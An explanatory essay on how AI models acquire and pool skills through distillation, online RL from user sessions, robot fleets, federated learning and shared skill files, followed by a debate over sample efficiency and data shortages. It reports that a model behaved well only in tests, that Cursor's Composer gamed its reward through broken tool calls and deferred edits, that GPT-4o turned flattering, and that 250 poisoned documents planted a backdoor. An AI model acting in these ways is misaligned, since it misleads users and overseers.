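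Copying a skill also copies its faults. Suppose a million of the billion invoices contain an unusual discount clause, and any learner has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding it. If many clerks check the invoices, about a tenth of them will misunderstand the clause, so about 100,000 invoices will be handled wrongly. If one model checks them all, there is a 90 per cent chance of no such mistakes and a 10 per cent chance of a million. The average is still 100,000, but the model's worst case is ten times that.

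Checking is also harder, because a second copy of the model would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes, whereas a second clerk would catch about nine in ten of the first clerk's. Real copies vary more than this, because each sees different instructions and chooses its words partly at random, but they still share any flaws in their weights.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to study. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton describes a model that learns to make parole decisions from racially biased records and reproduces the bias. He worries about this less than others do because researchers can freeze the model's weights and measure its discrimination, whereas people change their behavior when they know they are being measured.

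Freezing a model's weights ensures that the deployed model is the one that was tested, and a single fix can correct every copy. But the model may still behave differently in tests than in deployment, as Hacker-Opus showed by behaving well in tests without a clear grader.

### Passing a skill to another model

Developers can't copy a skill directly into a smaller model or a new design, because the new model's weights don't correspond to the old one's. They can instead use distillation, which trains the new model (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher). Hinton calls similar imitation between people slow and painful. It is much faster for language models, because the teacher can generate millions of examples and give the student its probabilities for every next token.

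The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, measures the saving. Its researchers started with a model of 8 billion weights that had already learned from a stronger model's answers. They trained one copy further with RL and another with on-policy distillation from the stronger model. The scores are for the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

| Further training | Average score | Problems solved at least once in 64 tries | GPU-hours |
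|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a larger gain with a tenth of the compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes savings of this kind to feedback on every token instead of one reward per attempt. The 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to train the teacher, which had to learn the skill first.

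Later methods need even less compute for this step. The method in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) generates the student's attempts and the teacher's scores once, before training. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, this cut the compute for 100 training steps from 56.8 GPU-hours to about 5. The developer can also reuse the stored attempts with a different teacher.

A model needs many resources to learn a skill the first time because it has to find out what works, through thousands of failed attempts or with the help of paid experts. Later models can learn directly from the behaviour that succeeded. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, up to a certain amount of compute, distillation beats ordinary pretraining when a teacher already exists or will train many students. If a developer needs only one student and has no teacher, training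 the student directly is the better choice.

An experiment with the Atari game *Centipede* shows the same pattern on a small scale. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) describes a method that compresses what an agent needs to learn into a tiny artificial dataset. Making the dataset took more compute than training one agent by RL, but each further agent then trained in 0.18 seconds instead of 54 minutes and scored about the same. The method did much worse on *Pong*, so the saving depends heavily on the game.

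Distillation can pass on the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, so an error may outlast the model that first made it. Distillation also lets competitors acquire a skill without paying the original cost of developing it. Patel suggests this is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, since anyone who can use a model's public interface can collect its answers. The short gap is indirect evidence, because competitors also learn from published research and hire each other's staff.

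Competition of this kind can prevent the first developer from recovering its costs, even when the skill is cheap for everyone else. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that 16 labs had overtaken the original GPT-4, and that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. In the invoice example, a price of 50 cents would cover the cost of running the model but none of the $50 million.

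## Pooling the experience of deployed copies

A model that checks invoices for thousands of companies sees more of them in a day than a clerk sees in a career, including kinds its training never covered. If its weights stay fixed, it learns nothing lasting from them. Pooling the experience of its deployed copies would let the model learn from this work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that labs spend 30 to 50 per cent of their compute on running models for users, and calls it a waste that this work does so little to improve the models.

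If 100,000 copies of a model each work for an hour, they gather 100,000 hours of experience. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to gather as much. The model still needs as many samples as before, but it gets them sooner, and customers pay much of the cost of collecting them.

An hour of experience from each of 100,000 copies also differs from 11 years in one job. No copy works past its first hour, so the pool contains nothing about how a decision turns out a month later.

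### How much each extra copy adds

A training update is an estimate of how the weights should change, made from a limited sample of experience. If each copy's estimate has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the average over K copies has standard deviation σ/√K. Averaging over 100 copies cuts the error to a tenth, and averaging over 10,000 cuts it to a hundredth.

Once the noise is small compared with the change itself, cutting it further hardly helps. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI derived an approximate rule for this. If an update based on unlimited data would lower the loss by P_max, an update based on K samples lowers it by

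P(K) = P_max · K/(K + N)

Here N, the noise scale, is the number of samples at which an update makes half the maximum progress. If N is 1,000, the results are:

| Samples in the update | Share of the maximum progress |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Ten updates on 10,000 samples each would therefore make about nine times as much progress as one update on 100,000. But after each update the developer has to send the new weights to the copies and wait for fresh results. With a large enough fleet, this delay limits progress more than the number of copies does.

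The noise scale is higher when feedback is less reliable, so very large fleets are most useful for weak signals, such as whether a user kept a suggestion. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale also grows during training.

Averaging also removes whatever the copies don't have in common. Suppose 10,000 companies each have their own limit above which a manager must approve an invoice. Pooled training can teach the model that such limits exist and where companies usually record them, but it can't do much to teach any one company's limit, which appears in only a tiny share of the data.

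*Continual Learning* is a talk by Karanam about his company Trajectory, which sells this kind of training. He sorts lessons by how widely they apply. If a tool keeps failing when agents call it in a certain way, the lesson belongs in the weights because it applies to every copy. One user's dislike of a feature belongs in the text that the model reads at the start of that user's sessions, as does a fact such as a company's removal from the stock exchange.

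### Training one model on everyone's sessions

The most direct way to pool experience is to train one central model on records of the copies' work, then send the updated weights to every copy. The code editor company Cursor does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

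0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor's RL method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases each update before it computes the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles about 25 to 33 million requests.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, so it interrupted programmers less but didn't write more of their code.

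*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user sessions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3 per cent faster.

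These are small gains for so much data, although Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, which fits a high noise scale. They think it is still worth using because simulated environments reproduce a programmer's computer much more faithfully than the programmer.

Patel points out that online learning has so far succeeded only where millions of users provide data for the same objective. He knows of no product that trains its model's weights differently for different users. Training is so inefficient that one person's sessions contain too little data for this. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would test whether groups of that size also provide too little data.

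### Fleets of robots

Researchers pooled experience across robots before they did so across language models. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months, recorded more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects, and trained one network on all of them. In 2018, Google's QT-Opt system learned from 580,000 attempts and picked up unfamiliar objects 96 per cent of the time.

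*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a much larger fleet of 96 two-armed robots learning to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. The robots started with a shared policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. They then practised on their own, while people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table.

When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of the robot's recording from just before the end. It searched the whole fleet's successes for similar moments, then trained the policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments. In a test with 16 robots, the policy succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time with this search and 64.2 per cent without it.

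With all 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. With only eight robots, the rate fell below its starting level. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots do better than 16 robots that practise for six times as long.

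The large run collected 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours and finished within one working day. One robot would have needed about four weeks of nonstop work. The fleet saved time but did not learn efficiently, since it used all this practice on a task the policy could already do about four times in five.

The robots also had to work independently of one another, because attempts, resets and repairs took different amounts of time. The researchers replayed the day's records and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot.

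Each policy in that study learned one task. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. Their 16 robots gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours. The policy reached an average score of 0.95. On the four longest tasks, where robots got partial credit for each step, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the same method without the new experience.

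### Averaging separately trained weights

Copies can also train on their own data and send back only their weights. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced this approach, called federated learning, in 2016, and Google later used it to improve word prediction on phone keyboards. Each phone starts with the shared weights and trains on its owner's typing. A server then combines the results:

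w = Σ_k (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k are the weights from phone k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across all phones.

If every phone takes a single training step, the average is the same as one step on all the data together. Taking many steps between averages saves communication, but lets the copies drift apart when their data differ. Suppose that one weight stores the approval limit for invoices. One company has 9,000 invoices and a limit of $1,000, and another has 1,000 invoices and a limit of $10,000. The average is

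0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,900

which is wrong for both. A central model trained on all the invoices could at least notice that the limit depends on the company. Neither copy can learn that from its own data.

Averaging the copies' weights can fail even when all the copies produce the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct overall factor is 1. One copy learns the weights 2 and 0.5, and another learns 0.5 and 2, so both are correct. The averaged weights are 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56.

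In 2018, Yue Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 55 per cent when each device had examples of only one category. Giving every device the same small set of mixed examples recovered much of the lost accuracy. Averaging the devices' models more often also limits how far they drift apart, but requires more communication.

Federated averaging would require each copy of a frontier model to send its 10 terabytes of weights in every round, while the record of a million-token session takes up only a few megabytes. The method therefore suits small models on phones better than large ones, whose copies already run in data centres.

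### Sharing notes and skill files

Copies can also pool what they learn without changing any weights, by writing it down where other copies can look it up. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that serve different users. Their system shares procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, a shared note on writing code might include a step for checking the user's naming convention, which the agent then looks up in that user's own records.

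The table gives the share of steps that agents got right on Mind2Web, a test based on real websites.

| Model | No memory | Own user's experience | Own and other users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1% | 45.3% | 47.6% |

Sharing helped all four models, but less than a memory of the user's own past sessions did. The test also favours sharing, because Hu and colleagues removed each user's earlier visits to the same site. They found that other people's experience helps most when a user has little relevant experience of their own.

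Sharing too much can lower performance. Gemma scored 57.6 on a coding test when it saw only its own user's preferences, but 50.1 when it could also look up other users' preferences, which were labelled as such. *MemCo* (2026) likewise warns that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment.

A second experiment produced larger gains under easier conditions. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, where an agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each task four times. After each attempt it could write a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and in later attempts it could search the stored rules.

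When the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, an agent using Mistral Large, an openly available model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with a memory as without one. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral Large and 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 5.

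However, the tasks were the same each time, and a correction amounted to giving the agent the answer. The results show that an agent can store a solution and find it again, which is useful when customers keep making the same requests. They are weaker evidence that notes help with new problems. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system.

Some developers store longer instructions as skill files, which an agent loads when a task calls for them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for updating these files from users' sessions, with eight simulated users over six days. Each night, an agent compared the sessions that had used a given skill, looked for steps that worked for some users and failed for others, and edited the file. The system then ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day and released the new one only if it did better.

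Such checks matter because models often write poor skill files at the first attempt. In *SkillsBench* (2026), three agents that wrote their own files before each task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, while files prepared by people raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Skill∞* (2026) finds that software can close this gap by optimising the files. Its agent passed 60.7 per cent of tasks with optimised files, 56.4 per cent with files from people, 45.5 per cent with none and 42.9 per cent with files it had written unaided.

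Patel doubts that anyone can build a new skill through notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another beginner. The analogy works well for skills that need practice, but less well for a bank's rules, which someone had already written down.

### The Earthborne Rangers test

A stricter test uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have learned. It is played mostly with cards, and the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played the game's opening section 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count.

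The models' scores barely changed from the first game to the last and stayed far below the expert's 20 objectives out of 21. This was partly because they handled the game's main hazard, fatigue, poorly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest achievable score.

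Giving the models an expert's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Better notes alone would not have been enough, because the models also had trouble using good ones. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later had a larger effect.

Newer models learn from practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays two games without practice and two after eight practice games, and the better scores from each pair are compared. In July, models scored about the same or worse after practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Epoch AI has also seen more capable models take better notes. However, it dropped its tests with 18 games because the extra games made little difference.

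Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned it from the test. A discovery like this is easy to pool because one copy can describe it to all the others in a sentence. Skill at managing fatigue is harder to pass on because it depends on many small judgements in each round.

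### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a stream of new experience can overwrite what a model learned before. If most users ask for help with code, repeated training on coding may make the model worse at Portuguese, because little in the new data would correct the decline.

The usual remedy is to keep mixing in old data. Wang and colleagues trained on the fleet's latest attempts together with earlier demonstrations and recordings. While the robots were working, the researchers also froze the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions, and updated only the part that generates movements. Cursor's tests before each release are another safeguard, but they can detect a loss only in the skills they cover.

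A developer can also make smaller changes to the weights. Patel notes that RL and self-distillation both alter them very sparingly, so these methods should disturb older knowledge less than training on full transcripts would.

Writing notes doesn't change a model's weights, but an agent can lose information from its notes too. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which condensing an agent's memory lost 60 per cent of the facts in it. In their own experiment with pass-or-fail feedback, an agent that solved a task had an 88 per cent chance of solving it again on the next attempt.

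### Feedback that rewards pleasing the user

Random mistakes in users' feedback average out over many copies, but a bias that users share does not. If feedback overrates flattering answers by an amount b and also has random noise σ, its average squared error over K users is

b² + σ²/K

More users reduce only the second term. With millions of them, the developer gets a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.

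OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

Karanam recommends learning from what people do instead of what they say they like. He notes that programmers tend to accept whatever a coding agent offers and discover several changes later that it broke something. Their edits, undos and repeated requests are better evidence than acceptance, and a correction also shows the model what it should have done. Cursor follows the same principle when it measures whether an edit stays in the code.

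Behaviour can still be an unreliable basis for grading. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made a broken tool call, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

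Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work with real users than in a simulated environment, because real users notice when the work isn't done. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, but it doesn't apply to flattery, which people may reward because they like it.

### Poisoned input

If one user's session can change the model for everyone, an attacker can try to teach it something harmful. A large pool gives less protection than its size suggests. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, a phrase that made it produce gibberish. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger one had trained on over twenty times as much text.

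Developers can limit how much any one account contributes and filter the data before training. They can also check shared notes individually. The memory system that Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem used rejects malicious and low-value notes, and ranks notes partly by whether agents have found them useful. Agents can save a note only after they learn how the task turned out, which keeps confident mistakes out of the shared notes.

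The nightly comparison in *SkillClaw* is a further check, since a harmful edit would usually do worse on the day's tasks. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills can't get worse over time, but this holds only for the tasks they test. An edit that causes harm only when a rare phrase appears would probably pass. Notes are at least easier to repair than weights, because a developer who finds a bad note can delete it, while removing a lesson from a model's weights usually means going back to an earlier version.

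### Private data

Users' sessions contain medical questions, unreleased code and customers' names, and a model trained on them can memorise such details and repeat them to someone else. Federated learning keeps the original data on the device, but this isn't enough by itself to keep the data private. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from the weight updates that devices share.

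Differential privacy provides a firmer guarantee. The developer limits how much each person's data can affect an update, then adds random noise. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, any given result is almost equally likely with or without one person's data. The noise needed to achieve this does less harm in a large pool, because it is spread over more people. But the guarantee that protects a person's secrets also prevents the model from learning any lesson that appears only in that person's data.

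Karanam describes another approach, in which a company measures the statistical patterns in its customers' data, generates artificial examples with similar patterns, and trains only on those. An artificial example could still reveal a secret if it resembled a real record too closely.

### Companies that refuse to share

Many companies don't want their data to improve a shared model, even if nobody could trace the data back to them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains that a company's records may give it an edge, and that its competitors will also benefit from a model trained on those records.

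By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could both train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, but neither trained on business customers' data by default. In September 2026, Forethought described a promise never to train on a customer's data as the most successful sales pitch to businesses. The easiest data to pool therefore come from consumers, and developers can't use most of the records that would teach a model how companies work.

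Forethought suggests that AI companies could buy the data for more than its owner expects to earn by keeping it, perhaps paying in their own shares. The price could be high because a lesson from one company may be useful to thousands of others. But managers may prefer to keep running their own business, or hold out for more money.

A second remedy, which Forethought finds more convincing, is to train a separate version of the model for each company and let nobody else use it. The company keeps its advantage, and rivals come under pressure to accept similar deals. Staff may still resist training their replacement, and the company has to trust the provider to keep its word.

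An exclusive version also loses most of the benefit of pooling. If 100,000 copies work for 10,000 companies, each company has an average of ten. In an hour, those ten copies gather ten hours of experience, while the whole fleet gathers 11 years. The ten would have to work nonstop for more than a year to gather that much.

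## Whether these methods can stand in for human-like learning

None of these methods makes a model learn as much from one example as a person does. Greenblatt argues that it may not need to. He made the case briefly in 2025, in reply to an essay in which Patel called the lack of learning on the job a major obstacle for AI. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

1. How well a system performs depends on how much it has learned in total, not on how much it learned from each sample.
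2. Developers can make many of the samples a model needs by generating environments for it to practise in.
3. Where samples or feedback are still scarce, extra compute can replace some of them.
4. Every copy of a model has whatever one training run taught it, so developers can afford training that would be absurdly expensive for a single worker.
5. AI systems can therefore reach very high performance while still learning far less from each sample than people do.
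6. AI research is work of this kind, so AI will probably automate it fully before any system learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

The premise about total learning holds only if a model could reach a person's level with some finite amount of practice. A large fleet of copies can gather a thousand times as much practice in a day as a person can, but if the model's learning curve flattens out below the person's level, adding copies won't help.

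Greenblatt expects the curve to keep rising because he thinks people and AI systems differ only in degree in how they learn. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and updating efficiently, perhaps through something like RL in the brain. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update, but he thinks they are improving at both. In 2025, he also thought that something other than poor learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

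### A training run measured in human lifetimes

Greenblatt supports the forecast with a rough calculation. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected developers to reach training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If an AI system learned as efficiently as the best people and needed no more computation than a brain, one training run would give it about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that it would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. A system could therefore match human researchers while learning much less efficiently than people or using much more compute on each sample, so he expects automated research to come before AI that learns as efficiently as people with as little compute.

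The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain. Spread over thirty years, 3 × 10²³ operations is about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, discussed estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the low end, the training run used as much computation as about 100,000 lifetimes, and at the high end, about ten.

The calculation also assumes 3,300 lifetimes of different things to learn from. Going through one childhood 3,300 times would be like training on the same text for 3,300 epochs, where nearly all the later passes are wasted. Similarly, 3,000 legal careers would require that many careers' worth of cases. The result therefore covers only compute and doesn't show where the experience would come from.

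The same figures suggest that human learning uses a lot of computation. Dividing 3 × 10²³ operations by Patel's 200 million tokens gives 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per token of language. Training a model with 5 trillion weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 3 × 10¹³ per token. The brain may therefore do fifty times as much computation per token, although it uses most of that for seeing, moving and everything else a body does. Greenblatt notes that if efficient learning takes that much computation in machines too, it may not lead to superhuman ability so quickly.

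### Byrnes's restaurant

Byrnes doubts that developers can produce the training samples these methods need. If an AI system has to run a restaurant, he expects people with Greenblatt's view to propose a research project, such as collecting emails and files from many successful restaurant owners and training on them, or building a "Sim Restaurant" for RL. Restaurant owners don't learn the trade that way, and the project might be slow or expensive, or even impossible if nobody kept the right records. Byrnes accepts that if such projects were always about as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning, the difference in method would hardly affect how fast AI progresses.

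Greenblatt replies that people would also do better at hard tasks if they built training material for themselves, especially if they could learn a skill once and then copy it. He thinks people invest too little in this. His argument has some support, since airline pilots rehearse engine fires in simulators and law students argue mock trials. But a flight simulator works because engineers know the equations of flight. A restaurant simulator could let a manager practise handling the staff rota, the fish order and a double booking, but it couldn't show whether there is enough demand on the street for another Thai restaurant.

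He adds that an AI system with human-level general ability could run a restaurant without a simulator, although a simulator might improve the system's performance enough to be worth building. That may be true, but it relies on the system learning the job as it goes, which is the ability that generated practice was supposed to replace. His reply covers slow or expensive projects well but hardly addresses impossible ones.

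Designing the practice is also a problem, because a model that has never run a restaurant may not know which difficulties to put in the simulator. This is partly offset by the fact that asking a good question takes less expertise than answering it. A student can list the confusing passages in a textbook long before understanding them, and a model could turn such a list into tasks, train on them and then notice harder ones. This can continue as long as there is eventually some way to check the answers. A textbook often provides one, but a restaurant owner may never find out why takings fall every Tuesday.

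Byrnes also objects that people often do things nobody has done before, so there are no samples and "sample efficiency" means nothing. Greenblatt answers that the comparison still makes sense wherever a person and a machine learn from the same data. Where the person isn't learning, he says, any difference must come from some other ability. He admits that the line between these cases is fuzzy.

### Outcomes that come late and only once

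A related difficulty is that nobody can rerun elections, lawsuits or new companies, and Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that each may take months or years to produce its single result.

Suppose a way of campaigning raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,560 races that used the method and another 1,560 that didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect from results alone, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The United States fills about 470 seats in Congress every two years, so even a study of every congressional race would take about 13 years, and campaigning would have changed by then. Running more copies of a model wouldn't shorten the study, because it wouldn't produce more elections.

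People don't learn politics from election results alone either. A campaign has only one final result, but it gives plenty of feedback along the way to anyone able to use it. Patel's example of a master politician is Lyndon Johnson, who won the 1948 Democratic runoff for a Texas Senate seat by 87 votes, amid strong evidence of ballot fraud. That result can't have taught him much about which of his speeches worked. Presumably he learned more from thousands of smaller exchanges, in which he could see at once that a donor was hesitating or a crowd had gone quiet.

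According to Patel, the labs are betting that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce a model that handles unfamiliar problems and learns quickly within a session. Its inefficiency in training would then matter little. It might not even need to update its weights on the job, because a long enough session could hold as much experience as a new employee gains in the six months it might take to become useful.

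Patel considers it an open question whether this would work even if labs spent a trillion dollars on environments. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. If practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, Patel asks, why should practice on office work carry over to founding a company? Xi and colleagues found limited transfer between environments in their experiments, which gives him some support. He also points out that a copy would lose whatever it learned in its six months unless something moved that knowledge into the weights.

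However, learning within a session has improved quickly. In July, models playing the board game Earthborne Rangers barely got better with practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that they improve almost as much as people do. This supports the labs' reply, but unlike an election, a board game has fixed rules and a score at the end of every game.

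Ordinary office work is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This shortfall is evidence against the conclusion that AI systems already perform very well at most work. It doesn't show that poor learning is the cause, since a model that knows an organisation's habits can still make careless mistakes.

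### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects the idea that once AI automates AI research, it will soon become superintelligent at everything else without leaving the data centre. He argues that most skills need practice, that AI companies lack the data for it, and that neither better algorithms nor simulations can make up for data that don't exist.

Even an algorithm that learns a thousand times more from its data learns nothing without data. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing models to their present level at writing software would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work already lack the data they need. The web is full of descriptions of the work and advice about it but has no step-by-step record of anyone doing it, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary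 instead of games. Code is the exception because the work itself is text that can be found on the web.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. One is that AI researchers with no access to the real task can't tell whether their models are getting better at it. He notes that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Researchers without that access would raise scores like these and mistake the result for skill. Reed's title comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

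The other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want depends on choices they haven't made yet, so even a better simulator couldn't capture that information, because it doesn't exist yet. On this view, a benchmark for running a restaurant is informative only if it uses a real restaurant.

Reed is right that nobody can train for such things in advance, but a restaurant manager has "zero data" only until the restaurant opens. By the end of the first evening, the manager knows which dishes came back half-eaten. From then on, sample efficiency matters enormously, because one learner may need a week of business to learn what takes another a thousand weeks. Reed anticipates this and asks how researchers confined to a data centre could design a good method for learning on the job, or choose between two of them, without a varied set of real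 problems to test them on.

Reed's conclusion is less opposed to Greenblatt's than it looks. Greenblatt's argument doesn't require AIs to do all their learning inside a data centre, and pooling the experience of deployed copies is one way to get the practice that Reed considers necessary. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through slow and expensive deployment, perhaps with AI companies taking over one industry at a time, and he expects the owners of useful records to have more bargaining power than they realise. He denies that developers can generate most of the samples themselves, but he exempts coding, so he gives little reason to doubt that AI can automate AI research.

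A reader's comment identifies a weak point in Reed's essay, which treats a model's range as growing steadily with the data it practises on. Networks sometimes begin to generalise suddenly after long training, so a few industries where deployment is easy might provide enough practice for many others. The commenter admits that nobody knows where the threshold for this would be.

### Forethought's analysis of data shortages

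The research group Forethought published the fullest answer to this kind of objection in September 2026. It distinguished three kinds of data shortage. A company may lack quantity (more data like the data it has), quality (examples of the same skills at a higher level) or coverage (data on skills that its collection doesn't include). Forethought then examined how each shortage would affect AI research before and after AI automates it, and later the rest of the economy.

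Forethought thinks data shortages could cause significant delay before automation. Code is plentiful, but there is far less data that demonstrates research judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time. If RL continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of their work. Forethought is conceding a point to the sceptics here, and it applies directly to Greenblatt's forecast about AI research.

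Forethought sets the start of rapid progress at "AI-human parity", when a company would advance as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It doesn't expect the amount of data to be a serious limit after that, because software progress means getting the same ability from less data and compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Quality is harder to maintain. Today's best training material comes from human experts or from complex software that people wrote. To go beyond what experts can provide, AI systems would have to construct better demonstrations and harder problems than any that exist. Forethought believes this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it, but it expects progress to slow once training material has to surpass what experts can provide.

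AI models could match people at the techniques they inherited but fall behind at the ones they invent, a problem Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Models learn about the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI system invents a successor, the only material on it will be the system's own write-up, and a model with poor sample efficiency learns little from a single paper. Companies can make up for this by generating many varied examples of the new technique, but that takes time and compute.

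Forethought argues that these costs would delay progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose the first major advance takes 12 months and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. The total time for all of them approaches

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If the tax makes every advance take 50 per cent longer, the total becomes 60 months, but each advance still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the tax instead grew, multiplying the time by 1.5 at the first advance, by 1.5² at the second and so on, each advance would take 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow down.

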